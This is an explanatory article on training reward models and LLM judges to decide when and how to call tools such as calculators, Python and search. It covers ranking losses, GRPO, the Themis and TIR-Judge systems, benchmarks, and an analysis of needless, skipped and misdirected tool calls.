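# Training reward models to decide when and how to call tools

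## Reward models, judges and tool calls

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores or ranks a language model's answers. Developers use reward models because nobody can write an exact rule for most of what people want from a language model, such as a reply that is both helpful and true. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model being trained, called the policy model, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A reward model can also improve results without further training. In best-of-N sampling, the policy model writes N answers to the same question, and the reward model picks the one the user sees.

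A conventional reward model relies only on its own weights. If an answer contains a long multiplication or a claim about last week's news, the model scores it without calculating or looking anything up. In *Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling*, Li, Chai and colleagues (2023) list the resulting weaknesses, which include arithmetic, recent events and languages with little training data. They note that human labelers often check such answers with a calculator or a search engine, and they give their reward model the same tools. Even with these tools, the reward model still has to learn when to check an answer, what to send to the tool, and how far to rely on the result.

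### Preference pairs and the ranking loss

Most reward models learn from preference pairs. A pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ ($w$ for "winner") and a rejected answer $y_l$ ($l$ for "loser"). The preference may come from a person who read both answers and chose one, or from an answer key that shows one is right and the other wrong.

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the usual training rule from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. The reward model, with adjustable weights $\theta$, gives each answer a score $r_\theta(x,y)$. The probability that the preferred answer wins is then $\sigma(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training lowers the pairwise ranking loss, which is the average negative logarithm of that probability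 over the dataset $D$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

If both answers get the same score, the loss for that pair is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 when the preferred answer is two points ahead and rises to 2.13 when it is two points behind. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change it, and a score of 7 has no meaning on its own.

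Developers usually build a reward model by taking a language model and adding a small linear layer that converts its last internal state into a single number. This design takes little compute to run, but it has no step between reading an answer and scoring it where the model could call an outside program. It also leaves no record of why one answer scored higher than another.

### From a bare score to a written verdict

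A judge is a reward model that writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. The first judges were general language models prompted to judge answers. Lambert reproduces a well-known prompt from MT-Bench, a test of chat models. The prompt instructs the model to compare two answers, explain the comparison briefly, and finish with a fixed mark for the first answer, the second answer or a tie. It also instructs the model to ignore the answers' order and length, which can bias a judge. Researchers later trained models specifically for judging. Because a judge produces text, it can also write a request to a program, which is why nearly all research on reward models with tools concerns judges.

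Verdicts come in three formats, which Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, define as follows:

- In pointwise judging, the judge reads one answer $y$ and returns a score $s_\theta(x,y)$.
- In pairwise judging, it reads two answers and returns the better one.
- In listwise judging, it reads more than two answers and returns the position of the best.

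The judging format affects how hard the task is. A pointwise judge scores each answer without the competing one, so its scale has to stay consistent from one judgment to the next. On a benchmark of objectively right and wrong answers, Xu and colleagues measured 61.9% accuracy for Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash as a pointwise judge and 74.8% as a pairwise judge, both without tools. Accuracy figures from different formats are therefore not directly comparable, because they don't measure the same skill. Pointwise judging is still useful because RLHF often needs a reward for a single answer.

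### The trajectory of a judgment

A tool call is a request that the judge writes to an outside program, such as a Python interpreter or a search engine. The tool output is the text that the program returns. A judge may alternate between reasoning and calling several times, and the whole sequence up to and including the verdict is its trajectory. Xu and colleagues write round $k$ of the sequence like this:

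$$(r_k, c_k) \sim J(x \oplus s_{k-1}), \qquad o_k = I(c_k), \qquad s_k = s_{k-1} \oplus r_k \oplus c_k \oplus o_k$$

Here $x$ is the material being judged and $s_{k-1}$ is the text accumulated in earlier rounds. In round $k$, the judge $J$ adds reasoning $r_k$ and code $c_k$, and the interpreter $I$ runs the code and returns the output $o_k$. The sign $\oplus$ denotes concatenation, so the judge reads each output before continuing. After the last round, $T$, the judge writes its verdict, $a \sim J(x \oplus s_T)$. A judge that makes no call goes straight from reasoning to verdict.

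The judge writes the reasoning, the tool calls and the verdict, and the tools return the outputs. At each point, the judge has some probability of writing a call. Those probabilities, across all situations, make up its tool policy, which training can change.

Themis (Li et al., 2023) uses a similar loop. The model writes a "thought", makes a tool call (the "action") and receives the output (the "observation"). After the last observation, it writes a rationale, and an added layer turns the accumulated text into a number, so the ranking loss above still applies.

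### Two letters and forty Os

Xu and colleagues give an example of the loop in its shortest form. A user asks for a letter to a friend who has recently moved away, written in English and entirely in capitals, with the letter O appearing at least 40 times. Response A is all in capitals, but Response B uses lower case in a few places, including the word "remember" in the middle of a line, so the right verdict is A.

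The judge without tools is Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. It counts the Os in each letter phrase by phrase and finds one in "MY DEAREST FRIEND", which has none. Its subtotals for letter A add up to 26, but it gives the total as 23. Its total for letter B is 20, so it finds both letters short of 40. It also marks the capitals requirement as met for both letters, missing the lower-case words in B. It prefers B on the grounds that B has more Os, although its own total is higher for A.

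The other judge is TIR-Judge, which Xu and colleagues trained to write and run Python. It lists two checks, then writes a short program that counts the Os and compares each letter with an upper-case copy of itself. The output shows that A has 58 Os and is all capitals, while B has 60 Os and is not all capitals. The judge answers A. In the notation above, $r_1$ is the list of checks, $c_1$ is the program, and $o_1$ holds the four results, which the verdict follows.

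TIR-Judge still had to interpret Python's counts to pick the winner. Both letters pass the threshold of 40 Os, so the capitals requirement separates them. A judge that simply preferred the higher count would have wrongly chosen letter B, even with correct counts.

The developers chose this case as an illustration, so it is weak evidence of how often such cases occur. Xu and colleagues print only shortened versions of both letters, so readers cannot recount the Os. Training and Python may both have contributed to the difference between the two judges, because TIR-Judge started as Qwen3-8B but has since gone through reinforcement learning.

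### Learning from the verdict alone

Reinforcement learning can improve a judge without anyone marking its individual steps. The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), or a close variant of it, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a model to solve mathematics problems. For each question, the model under training writes a group of $G$ trajectories, and each trajectory receives a reward $R_i$. For a judge this is typically a verdict reward: 1 if the verdict matches the known label and 0 if it does not. The algorithm then computes how far each trajectory stands above or below its own group, a quantity called the advantage:

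$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

A positive advantage makes the tokens (the word fragments that a model writes one at a time) of that trajectory more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. A limit on how much a single update can gain by shifting a token's probability helps keep training stable, as does a penalty for drifting away from a frozen reference copy of the model. Suppose a judge writes eight trajectories for the two letters and six of them end in the right verdict. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct trajectory gets an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. If only two of the eight were correct, those two would get +1.73 each. If all eight reach the same verdict, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.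 An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second large network to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average instead, so it doesn't have to train that network.

The weakness of this scheme is that it gives every token in a trajectory the same credit. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to training on the final verdict, which it calls the dominant approach for judges. The paper is about the choice of criteria in matters of taste, but the objection also applies to tool calls. If a trajectory contains one decisive call and two needless ones, a correct verdict reinforces all three. Here and below, a call is needless if the verdict would have been just as accurate without it.

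### Models that grade other models' tool calls

Many papers with "tool" and "reward model" in their titles concern a different task, in which the reward model grades another model's tool calls. *One Model to Critique Them All* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a family of such models called ToolRM. ToolRM reads a conversation and two candidate replies, which may contain requests to outside functions such as a flight search, then writes an evaluation and names the better reply. It doesn't run any calls itself. A separate paper, *ToolRM* (2025), uses the same name for another set of models with the same kind of task.

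Agent-RRM cannot call tools, but it is even easier to mistake for a judge that can, because its input is full of tool use. In *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents*, Fan, Feng and colleagues (2026) give an agent six tools, including web search, a Python interpreter and a file reader. Agent-RRM then reads the agent's record and produces a line of reasoning, a critique of the flaws and a score between 0 and 1. If the agent reports a wrong figure from a web page, Agent-RRM can flag the figure as odd but cannot open the page to check it. TIR-Judge and Themis can call programs while they judge, so their training has to shape those calls.

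Fixed checking programs are a third category, because nothing in them is learned. Li, Tu and colleagues used one to label ToolRM's training data by comparing a model's function calls with a known correct set. The program gives a score of 0 if the number of calls differs or if a call appears twice. Otherwise, it matches each correct call to the model's closest call with the same function name and computes the share of arguments that agree. If the correct call has a city and a date, and the model gets only the city right, that call scores one half. The final score is the average over all the correct calls.

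Such a program is exact, takes little compute, and is hard to improve on where one exists. Anyone could write a few lines to test for capitals and forty Os, and they would check that one instruction more reliably than any judge. But somebody has to foresee the instruction, and the scorer for function calls works only if the correct calls are already available. A judge that can write code can produce a check for an instruction nobody prepared for, and it can weigh the result against qualities that no program measures, such as whether the letter sounds like one from a friend. However, the judge may write the wrong check, or write none when it should have.

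### How researchers measure judges

Reward models are mainly evaluated by ranking accuracy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) defines this as the share of test examples in which the reward model scores the better answer $y^+$ above all of the one or more worse answers $y^-_1,\dots,y^-_K$. Random guessing gives 50% with one worse answer and 25% with three. The measure is popular because it needs only preference labels. It also counts every mistake equally, which *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* argues is too coarse because different mistakes affect the training of a policy model differently.

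The most direct way to compare reward models is to train a policy model with each one and see which policy model people prefer. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) consider this too expensive for routine use. They ran the experiment once, with votes from a large crowd of users, to find which cheaper measurements best predict the outcome, and used the results to build the benchmark PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations). Work on judges with tools relies mainly on one half of PPE and on five other benchmarks. The sizes and categories below come from *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026).

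- PPE Correctness has 2,555 prompts with 32 model answers each, and takes its right-or-wrong labels from existing tests of knowledge, mathematics, science, programming and instruction following. The two letters come from the last of these.
- RewardBench, the first benchmark for reward models, covers general use, with reasoning as one part.
- RewardBench 2 has 1,865 samples on factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus and ties, and Xu and colleagues use it for listwise judging.
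- RM-Bench is another general benchmark, with chat and safety alongside reasoning.
- JudgeBench consists of pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, so factual and logical soundness decides the label.
- IFBench tests judgments of instruction following, including many requirements that a program cannot verify.

The choice of benchmark can reverse a ranking. Lambert writes that judges which reason in text tend to trail conventional reward models on the standard tests. Results collected by Xu and colleagues show this pattern on RewardBench, which tests general preferences. Skywork-Gemma-2-27B, a conventional model that gives only a score, reaches 93.8%, while the 32-billion-parameter version of RM-R1, a judge that reasons in text without tools, reaches 90.9%. The order reverses on PPE Correctness, which tests whether a model can tell right answers from wrong ones. RM-R1 scores 75.6%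 there, and Skywork scores 54.7%, only slightly better than chance. Part of that gap may come from format, since Skywork scores answers one at a time and RM-R1 compares them in pairs.

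## When a judge needs a tool

Every tool call costs time and money, and some calls make the verdict worse. A judge should therefore call a tool only when the expected improvement in its verdict is worth more than the call costs. Let $p_0$ be the probability that the judge reaches the right verdict on a case without the tool, and $p_1$ the probability with it. If a right verdict is worth $V$ and the call costs $c$ in the same units, the call is worth making when

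$$(p_1 - p_0)\,V > c$$

These examples use invented numbers, with $V = 1$ and a penalty of $c = 0.05$ per call. A judge has to decide which of two written letters contains at least the required number of O's. It is right 60% of the time by reading and 90% of the time by running a program. The call gains 0.30, which is more than the penalty, so it is worth making. The same judge then decides which of two chat replies is friendlier, and is right 85% of the time without a search engine and 84% with one. Searching loses 0.01 even without the penalty, so the judge shouldn't do it.

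The value of a right verdict, $V$, matters most when the gain in accuracy is small. A call that raises accuracy from 0.90 to 0.92 is not worth 0.05 if $V$ is 1, but it is if $V$ is above 2.5, as it might be when the verdict decides which medical answer a patient sees.

The gain is also the number of verdicts the tool corrects minus the number it spoils. In the chat example, the search engine might correct three verdicts in a hundred and spoil four, perhaps because the search results draw the judge's attention to facts irrelevant to friendliness.

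Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, set out a similar rule for models that answer questions rather than judge answers. They separate need (whether the model can do the task well enough alone), utility (how much the tool changes its score) and affordability (whether the gain justifies the cost). Need limits utility, since a judge that is already right 85% of the time can gain at most 15 percentage points from any tool. If the budget covers only $K$ calls, the best policy uses them on the $K$ cases with the largest positive gains.

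### Four ways to get a call wrong

A judge can make four kinds of error with a call:

- A needless call, as defined earlier, adds nothing to the verdict's accuracy.
- A skipped call is one the judge did not make, although it would have made the verdict more accurate.
- A malformed call never runs properly, for example because the code has a syntax error or the judge writes the request in the wrong format.
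- A misdirected call runs but answers the wrong question, as when the judge counts the Os in the user's request instead of in the letters.

Like a needless call, a misdirected call doesn't improve the verdict, but a better call would have. A judge that makes many needless calls should call less often, while one that makes many misdirected calls should write better requests. *Are Tools Always Beneficial?* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a misdirected call by a model that answers questions about images. Asked where a person is in relation to a car, the model zooms in on the car alone, which cuts out what it needs to see, and then answers wrongly.

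Other researchers classify tool-use failures differently. *ToolFailBench* (2026), a test of answering models, counts a call written as ordinary text as skipped, because no tool ran. It has a separate label for a model that makes the right call and then ignores the output. *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026) divides the unnecessary calls of vision-language models into calls with the wrong goal, calls to the wrong tool, calls that fetch the same evidence again, and calls whose evidence the model never uses. In the models it compares, calling the wrong tool is the most common of these failures once training has reduced repetition.

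Agreement between a judge and a tool does not show that the call was needless. Suppose a judge works out that 17 × 24 is 408, then runs the multiplication in Python and gets the same answer. The call is needless if the judge always gets this product right, but useful if the judge gets it wrong one time in ten, because the call would catch the error. Such calls are hard to classify because the trajectory looks the same in both cases.

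Conversely, a pairwise judge that cannot count letters can still pick the right response half the time by guessing. Even when it guesses right, it has skipped a call it needed, because running a program would have raised its accuracy on such cases.

### Why the prompt does not settle the matter

Whether a prompt needs a tool depends on the judge as well as the prompt. A multiplication that a large model does reliably may be too hard for a small one, so the same call can be needless for one judge and necessary for another. During training, *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) roughly sorts prompts into those that need a tool and those that don't, by asking a small language model, GPT-5 Nano, whether "a competent model" could answer the question without the tool.

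In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured how the need for tools varies among models that answer questions. They gave four models 4,000 arithmetic problems and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of factual reliability. Each model tried each question ten times without tools, and was counted as needing a tool for that question if it failed at least once. By this measure, Llama-3.2-3B needed a calculator for 52.1% of the arithmetic problems and Qwen3-8B for 14.4%.

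*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three questions a model must answer about itself: whether it can compute the result, whether it knows the fact, and whether it can follow a long procedure without making a mistake. A judge faces all three, for instance when it checks a multiplication, a date or the output of a program.

Some cases require outside evidence no matter how much the judge knows. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent's record that looks complete but does not show the files the agent changed. Any judge has to open those files. A rule based on the type of task works well here, because the need for a tool does not depend on the judge.

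For the remaining cases, asking the model whether it needs a tool is a poor guide. When Cheng and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B, it answered "no" for every TruthfulQA question, although it had failed at least once on 27.9% of them. A model's internal activations are more informative. Sun and colleagues trained a simple classifier on these activations to predict whether the model would fail without a tool, before it wrote anything. Given one task that needed a tool and one that did not, the classifier ranked them correctly 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. The tasks ranged from very easy to practically impossible, which probably helped. A similar classifier from Cheng and colleagues did well on arithmetic but less well on TruthfulQA, where the wording of a question gives little sign of its difficulty.

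Deciding whether to call a tool involves predicting both whether the model needs it and whether the call would help. Wu and colleagues found the second much harder to predict, because it also depends on what the tool returns and how well the model uses it.

### Running the same judge with and without tools

The standard way to measure whether a model needs a tool is to compare its results on the same cases with and without it. Wu and colleagues use three conditions: no tool, a required call, and a free choice. The first two show how much the tool helps, and the third shows whether the model calls it at the right times. When GPT-OSS-120B described people and things mentioned in real chats, required web search raised its average score from 0.61 to 0.76. Search improved 44% of the 350 descriptions that had room for improvement and made worse 32% of the 150 that were already good.

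In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) compared judges with and without web search on pairs of long factual answers, with errors planted in one answer of each pair. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o picked the right answer 63% of the time, and a version that checked facts by web search did so 81% of the time. With a more elaborate prompt, which told the judge to write its own answer first, the figures were 78% and 80%. The search steps were the same in both comparisons, so the apparent gain from search fell from 18 points to 2 mainly because the judge without search had improved. The version with search also had its own instructions for the final decision, so search alone may not account for even the 18-point gain.

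Such comparisons work for averages but can mislead about single cases. In the invented counting example, if the two runs are independent, the judge is wrong without the program and right with it in 36% of paired runs ($0.40 \times 0.90$). The tool makes no visible difference in 58% and seems to do harm in 6%, even though the call is always worth making. In the chat example, search seems to help in 13% of paired runs and to hurt in 14%, and nearly all of this is chance. Only repeated runs of the same case can show whether a call is useful or the result was luck.

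The same problem affects the "optimal" scores that Wu and colleagues report, which take the better of the two results for each case. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without search and 0.86 with it, but 0.94 under this rule. They call the rule an upper bound and say no model could follow it in advance. Part of the gap may be luck, since they ran GPT-5.5 with random sampling. In the chat example, choosing the better of two independent runs would give an accuracy of 0.98 even though the tool is useless.

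Repeated runs also need a rule for deciding when a model can manage without tools. In *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement*, Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026) train models that answer questions by searching, and count a question as known if any one run without tools is right. This is reasonable for open questions, where a guess is rarely right. It would fail for a pairwise judge, which could guess at random and still be right at least once in four runs 94% of the time. The rule that Cheng and colleagues use, ten right answers out of ten, is too strict, since a judge with 95% accuracy would fail it 40% of the time. In their own results, raising the number of runs from 5 to 15 increased the average share of arithmetic problems counted as needing a tool from 26.2% to 34.7%. For judges, it would be safer to estimate both accuracies from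 many runs and put them into the formula above.

The conditions with and without tools may also differ in more than the calls. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) tested six answering models on questions they could answer from memory, with a related but useless tool available. The tool's presence cut the share of questions answered from 98.2% to 63.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of trials. If judges react the same way, researchers who compare them with and without tools will mistake harm from the tool descriptions in the prompt for harm from the calls.

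### How often models call at the wrong times

The 2026 studies that count needless and skipped tool calls all tested models that answer questions, not judges. Cheng and colleagues compared the questions each model needed help to answer with the questions on which it called a tool. The table gives needless and skipped calls as shares of all questions.

| Model | Needless, arithmetic | Skipped, arithmetic | Needless, TruthfulQA | Skipped, TruthfulQA |
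|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 38.2% | 3.5% | 13.2% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.0% | 14.5% | 23.1% | 18.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.4% | 30.1% | 14.9% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.0% | 39.0% | 12.7% | 20.1% |

Qwen3-8B calls the calculator too often and the search engine too rarely, so a general instruction to call tools more or less often would fix one error and worsen the other. The "skipped" figures are probably too high by the definition used here, because Cheng and colleagues checked that the model failed without the tool but not that the tool would have helped.

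Sun and colleagues tested such instructions. By default, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Telling models that tools were expensive reduced calls on both easy and hard tasks. Qwen3-4B lost 17 points of accuracy on easy tasks and 42 on hard ones for each call saved per task. Asking models to reason first about whether they needed a tool lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 79.5% to 31.2%. The model wrote that it would call a tool but never produced a valid call.

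Overall accuracy can hide these differences. In *PRIOR*, Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a model that can zoom into images and run code. All three scored between 66% and 68% with tools available. One called a tool on 75% of questions and scored 0.02 points higher with tools than without. Another called a tool on 5.4% of questions and scored 2.7 points lower with tools than without. The calls alone would explain that loss only if they turned a right answer into a wrong one on about half the questions where the model made them, so having tools available may itself account for some of the loss.

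These rates may not carry over to judges. A judge sees the candidate answers, so if two of them give different totals, it can identify exactly what to check. It may also recognise a correct answer that it could not have produced. But a fluent wrong answer may lead it to skip the check.

### Four ways of selecting tools

You and colleagues sort existing judges by how they decide on a call.

With a fixed rule, the type of case determines the tool. VerifiAgent, for example, chooses its checks by the type of reasoning in the answer. Fixed rules are predictable, but they lead to needless calls on easy cases and no calls on hard cases whose type has no tool.

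With evidence-triggered selection, the judge reasons from the text by default and calls a tool when it finds too little support for a verdict. OpenReward uses retrieval this way. The method depends on the judge noticing what it doesn't know, and results from Cheng and colleagues suggest that models often fail to act on information about gaps in their knowledge even when their activations contain it.

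In observation-guided selection, the output of one call influences the next. You et al. put CodeVisionary in this category, which judges code using evidence from running it, static analysis, its user interface and the web. They also say it gathers that evidence in a planned order, so the boundary between this category and fixed rules is loose.

Active probing creates new evidence by running a test or acting on the software under review. The code checker that Findeis and colleagues built can do this by writing and running extra unit tests for a program. Their system first uses a language model to assess whether each tool would be useful for each answer. If no tool seems useful for either answer, an ordinary judge decides without tools. If tools seem useful for only one of the two, the system chooses at random between the ordinary judge and the one with tools.

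A developer can build all four kinds of selection with prompts and ordinary code. Xu and colleagues object that judges built this way never learn when and how to call a tool. They train TIR-Judge both on tasks where running code can settle the verdict, such as mathematics, and on tasks where it usually can't, such as dialogue and safety.

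## Learning tool use from demonstrations

One way to teach a judge to use tools is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on demonstrations. Each demonstration is a complete trajectory, usually written by a stronger model called the teacher. The judge, called the student, learns to reproduce it token by token. For reward models with tools, the idea goes back to Themis, which Li and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024.

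### The stages and the loss

Themis started as Vicuna-7B, an open chat model with 7 billion parameters. It judges one answer at a time, in five stages. In one example from Li and colleagues, Karlee has 100 grapes and three fifths as many strawberries, and gives each of two friends a fifth of each kind of fruit. In the answer under review, she has 94 pieces of fruit left.

- **Thought:** Themis writes that it should check the calculations with the calculator.
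- **Action:** It sends the calculator six calculations from the answer.
- **Observation:** The calculator reports that 60 − (2 × 12) is not 34.
- **Rationale:** Themis writes that the strawberry count is wrong, and so is the total.
- **Reward:** An added layer gives the answer its score.

The correct total is 96. The source dataset puts every calculation in double angle brackets, so Themis only had to copy each one into the call. If the calculations had been written in ordinary prose, Themis would have had to find them first.

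The training loss adds three language-modeling terms to the ranking loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} + \alpha\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{tool}(t)} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{Observation}(t)}\big) + \omega\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{Rationale}}\Big)$$

Each added term is low when the model gives a high probability to the tokens in the demonstration. The terms cover the tool call in round $t$, the tool output in that round and the final rationale. $T$ is the number of calls. Li and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1, and switch the output and rationale terms on or off by setting $\beta$ and $\omega$ to 1 or 0. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 leaves only the ranking loss, which gives the plain reward model they use for comparison.

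Li and colleagues found that the output term helps, even though a judge never has to write a tool output itself. They also removed 1% of the tool outputs at random during training to prepare Themis for tools that fail.

### How the demonstrations were made

Li and colleagues built TARA, a dataset with 13,604 training items and 1,469 test items. Each item has a question and two answers, one right or preferred and one worse. The dataset covers seven tools: a calculator, a code interpreter, a translator, a calendar, a weather service, Wikipedia search and Google search. An eighth category, "multi-tools", has questions that need the calendar first and then the weather service, such as what the weather was in a city some days after a given date.

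Li and colleagues filled in templates for the weather and calendar questions. They took the right weather answers from the weather service and altered them to make wrong ones. For the calculator, the translator and Wikipedia, they took questions and right answers from existing datasets and had GPT-4 write wrong answers that were hard to tell from the right ones. The wrong answers for code are programs that fail their tests. Only the Google items take both the better and the worse answer from an existing set of answer comparisons, WebGPT Comparisons.

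To produce the trajectories, a second GPT-4 agent read a question with one of its answers and wrote the thought and the tool call. A person ran the tool and recorded the output. A third GPT-4 agent then read everything so far and wrote the rationale. For the template questions, rules generated the calls as well.

Li and colleagues discarded trajectories that had an invalid format, took more than three steps, contained no relevant tool call or returned output with errors. They also matched GPT-4's wrong answers to the right ones in punctuation, spacing and sentence structure, so that a model could not spot the wrong answers by style.

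### Where the gain comes from

When trained on all the tools together, Themis picked the better answer in 93.3% of test items, compared with 75.6% for the plain reward model also built on Vicuna-7B. The table breaks this down by tool, with the last column calculated from the percentages and the number of test items. Li and colleagues list 166 calendar test items, but only 106 fits both their total and their percentages.

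| Tool | Test items | Plain model | Themis | Change in correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | 300 | 33.7% | 90.9% | +172 |
| Weather | 158 | 83.5% | 100% | +26 |
| Multi-tools | 144 | 81.3% | 99.3% | +26 |
| Code interpreter | 189 | 88.4% | 99.5% | +21 |
| Calendar | 106 | 84.0% | 100% | +17 |
| Calculator | 154 | 94.2% | 98.1% | +6 |
| Wikipedia search | 284 | 92.6% | 93.3% | +2 |
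| Google search | 134 | 72.4% | 64.9% | −10 |
| All | 1,469 | 75.6% | 93.3% | +260 |

About two thirds of the gain comes from translation. Without the 300 translation items, the plain model would score 86.4% and Themis 93.9%, and the gain would shrink from 17.7 points to 7.5.

The plain model's translation score is also hard to believe. Random guessing would give about 50%, and 33.7% on 300 items is too far below that to be bad luck. The plain model scored only 34.3% when Li and colleagues trained it on translation items alone, and a much smaller model, BERT-Large, scored 22.7% after training on all the tools. Li and colleagues do not explain these scores. The models may have learned a pattern that points to the right answer in the training items but the wrong one in the test items, or the two answers may often have received identical scores and the evaluation counted ties as errors. Either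 way, part of the 57-point gain probably reflects a fault in the comparison rather than the value of a translator.

On the weather questions, the plain model picks the right answer 83.5% of the time, even though it cannot look up the weather for the city and date in question. It may have memorized some of the weather, since the templates draw on fixed lists of cities and dates, or the altered answers may look implausible. Themis's perfect score is also less impressive because the right answers came from the same weather service that Themis calls, so it only has to check whether the answer matches the tool output.

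The calculator and Wikipedia tools made little difference. When Li and colleagues trained a separate model for each tool, the calculator version of Themis got 152 of 154 items right and the plain model got 151. If Themis without tools would do about as well as the plain model, almost all of its calculator calls were unnecessary.

Google search is the hardest test, because the answers are judged on overall quality and a search result may not show which is better. The plain model beat Themis by 97 correct verdicts to 87. Li and colleagues attribute this to the variety of sources, especially Reddit, which overlap with other categories and make the data harder to learn. The gap is small enough to be due to chance, and it reverses when they train on Google items alone (76.1% for Themis, 65.1% for the plain model). In a larger test on about 2,400 WebGPT comparisons, after training on many more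 preference pairs, Themis scored 69.5% and the plain model 66.7%. Themis therefore probably has an advantage on such comparisons, but a much smaller one than the overall average suggests.

### What the extra training contributed

Li and colleagues removed the added loss terms one at a time. Without the output term, average accuracy fell from 93.3% to 90.9%, entirely because accuracy on the multi-tools questions fell from 99.3% to 73.5%. Without the rationale term, the average fell to 89.3% and multi-tools accuracy to 68.7%. Multi-tools accuracy probably fell so far because the second call in these questions depends on the first output, since the judge needs the date before it can look up the weather. The two terms matter much less for a single lookup.

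Themis had access to its tools in both experiments. Li and colleagues did not test a plain reward model that receives the tool output along with the answer. That comparison would separate the value of the tool output from the value of learning to call the tools. It would be easy to run on TARA, because each category of question has a known tool or pair of tools, so a fixed rule could make the calls.

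Li and colleagues counted Themis's calls during training. The total rose at first and then fell, while the number of incorrect calls gradually declined. They conclude that Themis learned to call tools effectively. It plausibly learned to write calls in the correct form, but the counts do not show how many of the correct calls were needed. Themis called Google most often, which Li and colleagues compare to people's habit of turning to a search engine. In the mixed-tool results, it was also least accurate with Google.

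Learning the calls took substantial training. The plain Vicuna model performed best after one pass through the data, whereas Themis needed more. Li and colleagues also tried LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. With LoRA, the 7-billion-parameter Themis reached only 82.6%. A 33-billion-parameter version reached 90.7% with LoRA and 95.2% with full training.

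### Using Themis to train a policy model

Li and colleagues also tested whether a reward model with tools produces a better policy model. They fine-tuned Vicuna-7B on the right answers from part of TARA and then trained it further with PPO on another part. One version got its rewards from the plain reward model and the other from Themis.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a given text, so lower is better. It was 8.14 before PPO, 8.10 after PPO with the plain reward model and 7.88 after PPO with Themis. These differences are small, and perplexity does not show whether the answers are correct.

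The human evaluation is more informative. People compared the two models' answers to 200 prompts in four domains, and could call a tie. Li and colleagues report an average win rate of 32% for the model trained with Themis. They also write this as "+32%", which could mean the margin of wins over losses. The model trained with Themis did better in all four domains, with substantial gains on factual questions and arithmetic. In one example, a car with 1,728 miles on it uses up two 20-gallon tanks at 30 miles per gallon. The model trained with Themis gives the correct new total of 2,928 miles, while the other gives 2,128.

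The plain reward model may have been a weak baseline. It scored the wrong answer higher on about two thirds of the translation test items, and it may have made the same error on TARA's translation questions during PPO. Li and colleagues call the experiment preliminary.

### What a student can learn by copying

Demonstrations are good at teaching the form of a call. From a few thousand examples, a student can learn which tools exist, how to write a valid request and how to refer to the output in a rationale. Deciding whether to make the call is harder to learn this way, and the loss function shows why. Suppose that, in situations that look alike to the student, the teacher calls a tool in a share $q$ of the demonstrations. If the student calls with probability $p$, its expected loss at that point is

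$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest when $p = q$. If the teacher calls the calculator in 70% of such cases, the student learns to call it in 70% of them. The loss contains neither the accuracy that the call adds ($p_1 - p_0$) nor its cost $c$, although both determine whether the call is worth making.

In TARA, $q$ is effectively 1, because the filter removed every trajectory without a relevant call. Li and colleagues write that they mix in data without tools to teach Themis when to call, but the eight tool categories account for all 13,604 training items. One of their examples shows a needless call that may result from this lack of tool-free data. Themis reads an answer about the fight-or-flight response and writes that it doesn't need a tool because this is well-established knowledge. It then calls Google anyway, without a query, and gets back a dictionary entry for the word "none".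 Li and colleagues include the example to show that Themis can recover from a useless tool output in its rationale.

*Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) reports a similar effect in a 600-million-parameter model that answers questions rather than acting as a judge. On a set of 48 prompts that needed no tool call, the model answered 35% without one before fine-tuning on tool use and 0% afterwards. Across all 72 prompts that needed no call, the fine-tuned model called a tool on 70. This was one training run of a very small model, so the effect might be weaker in a larger judge.

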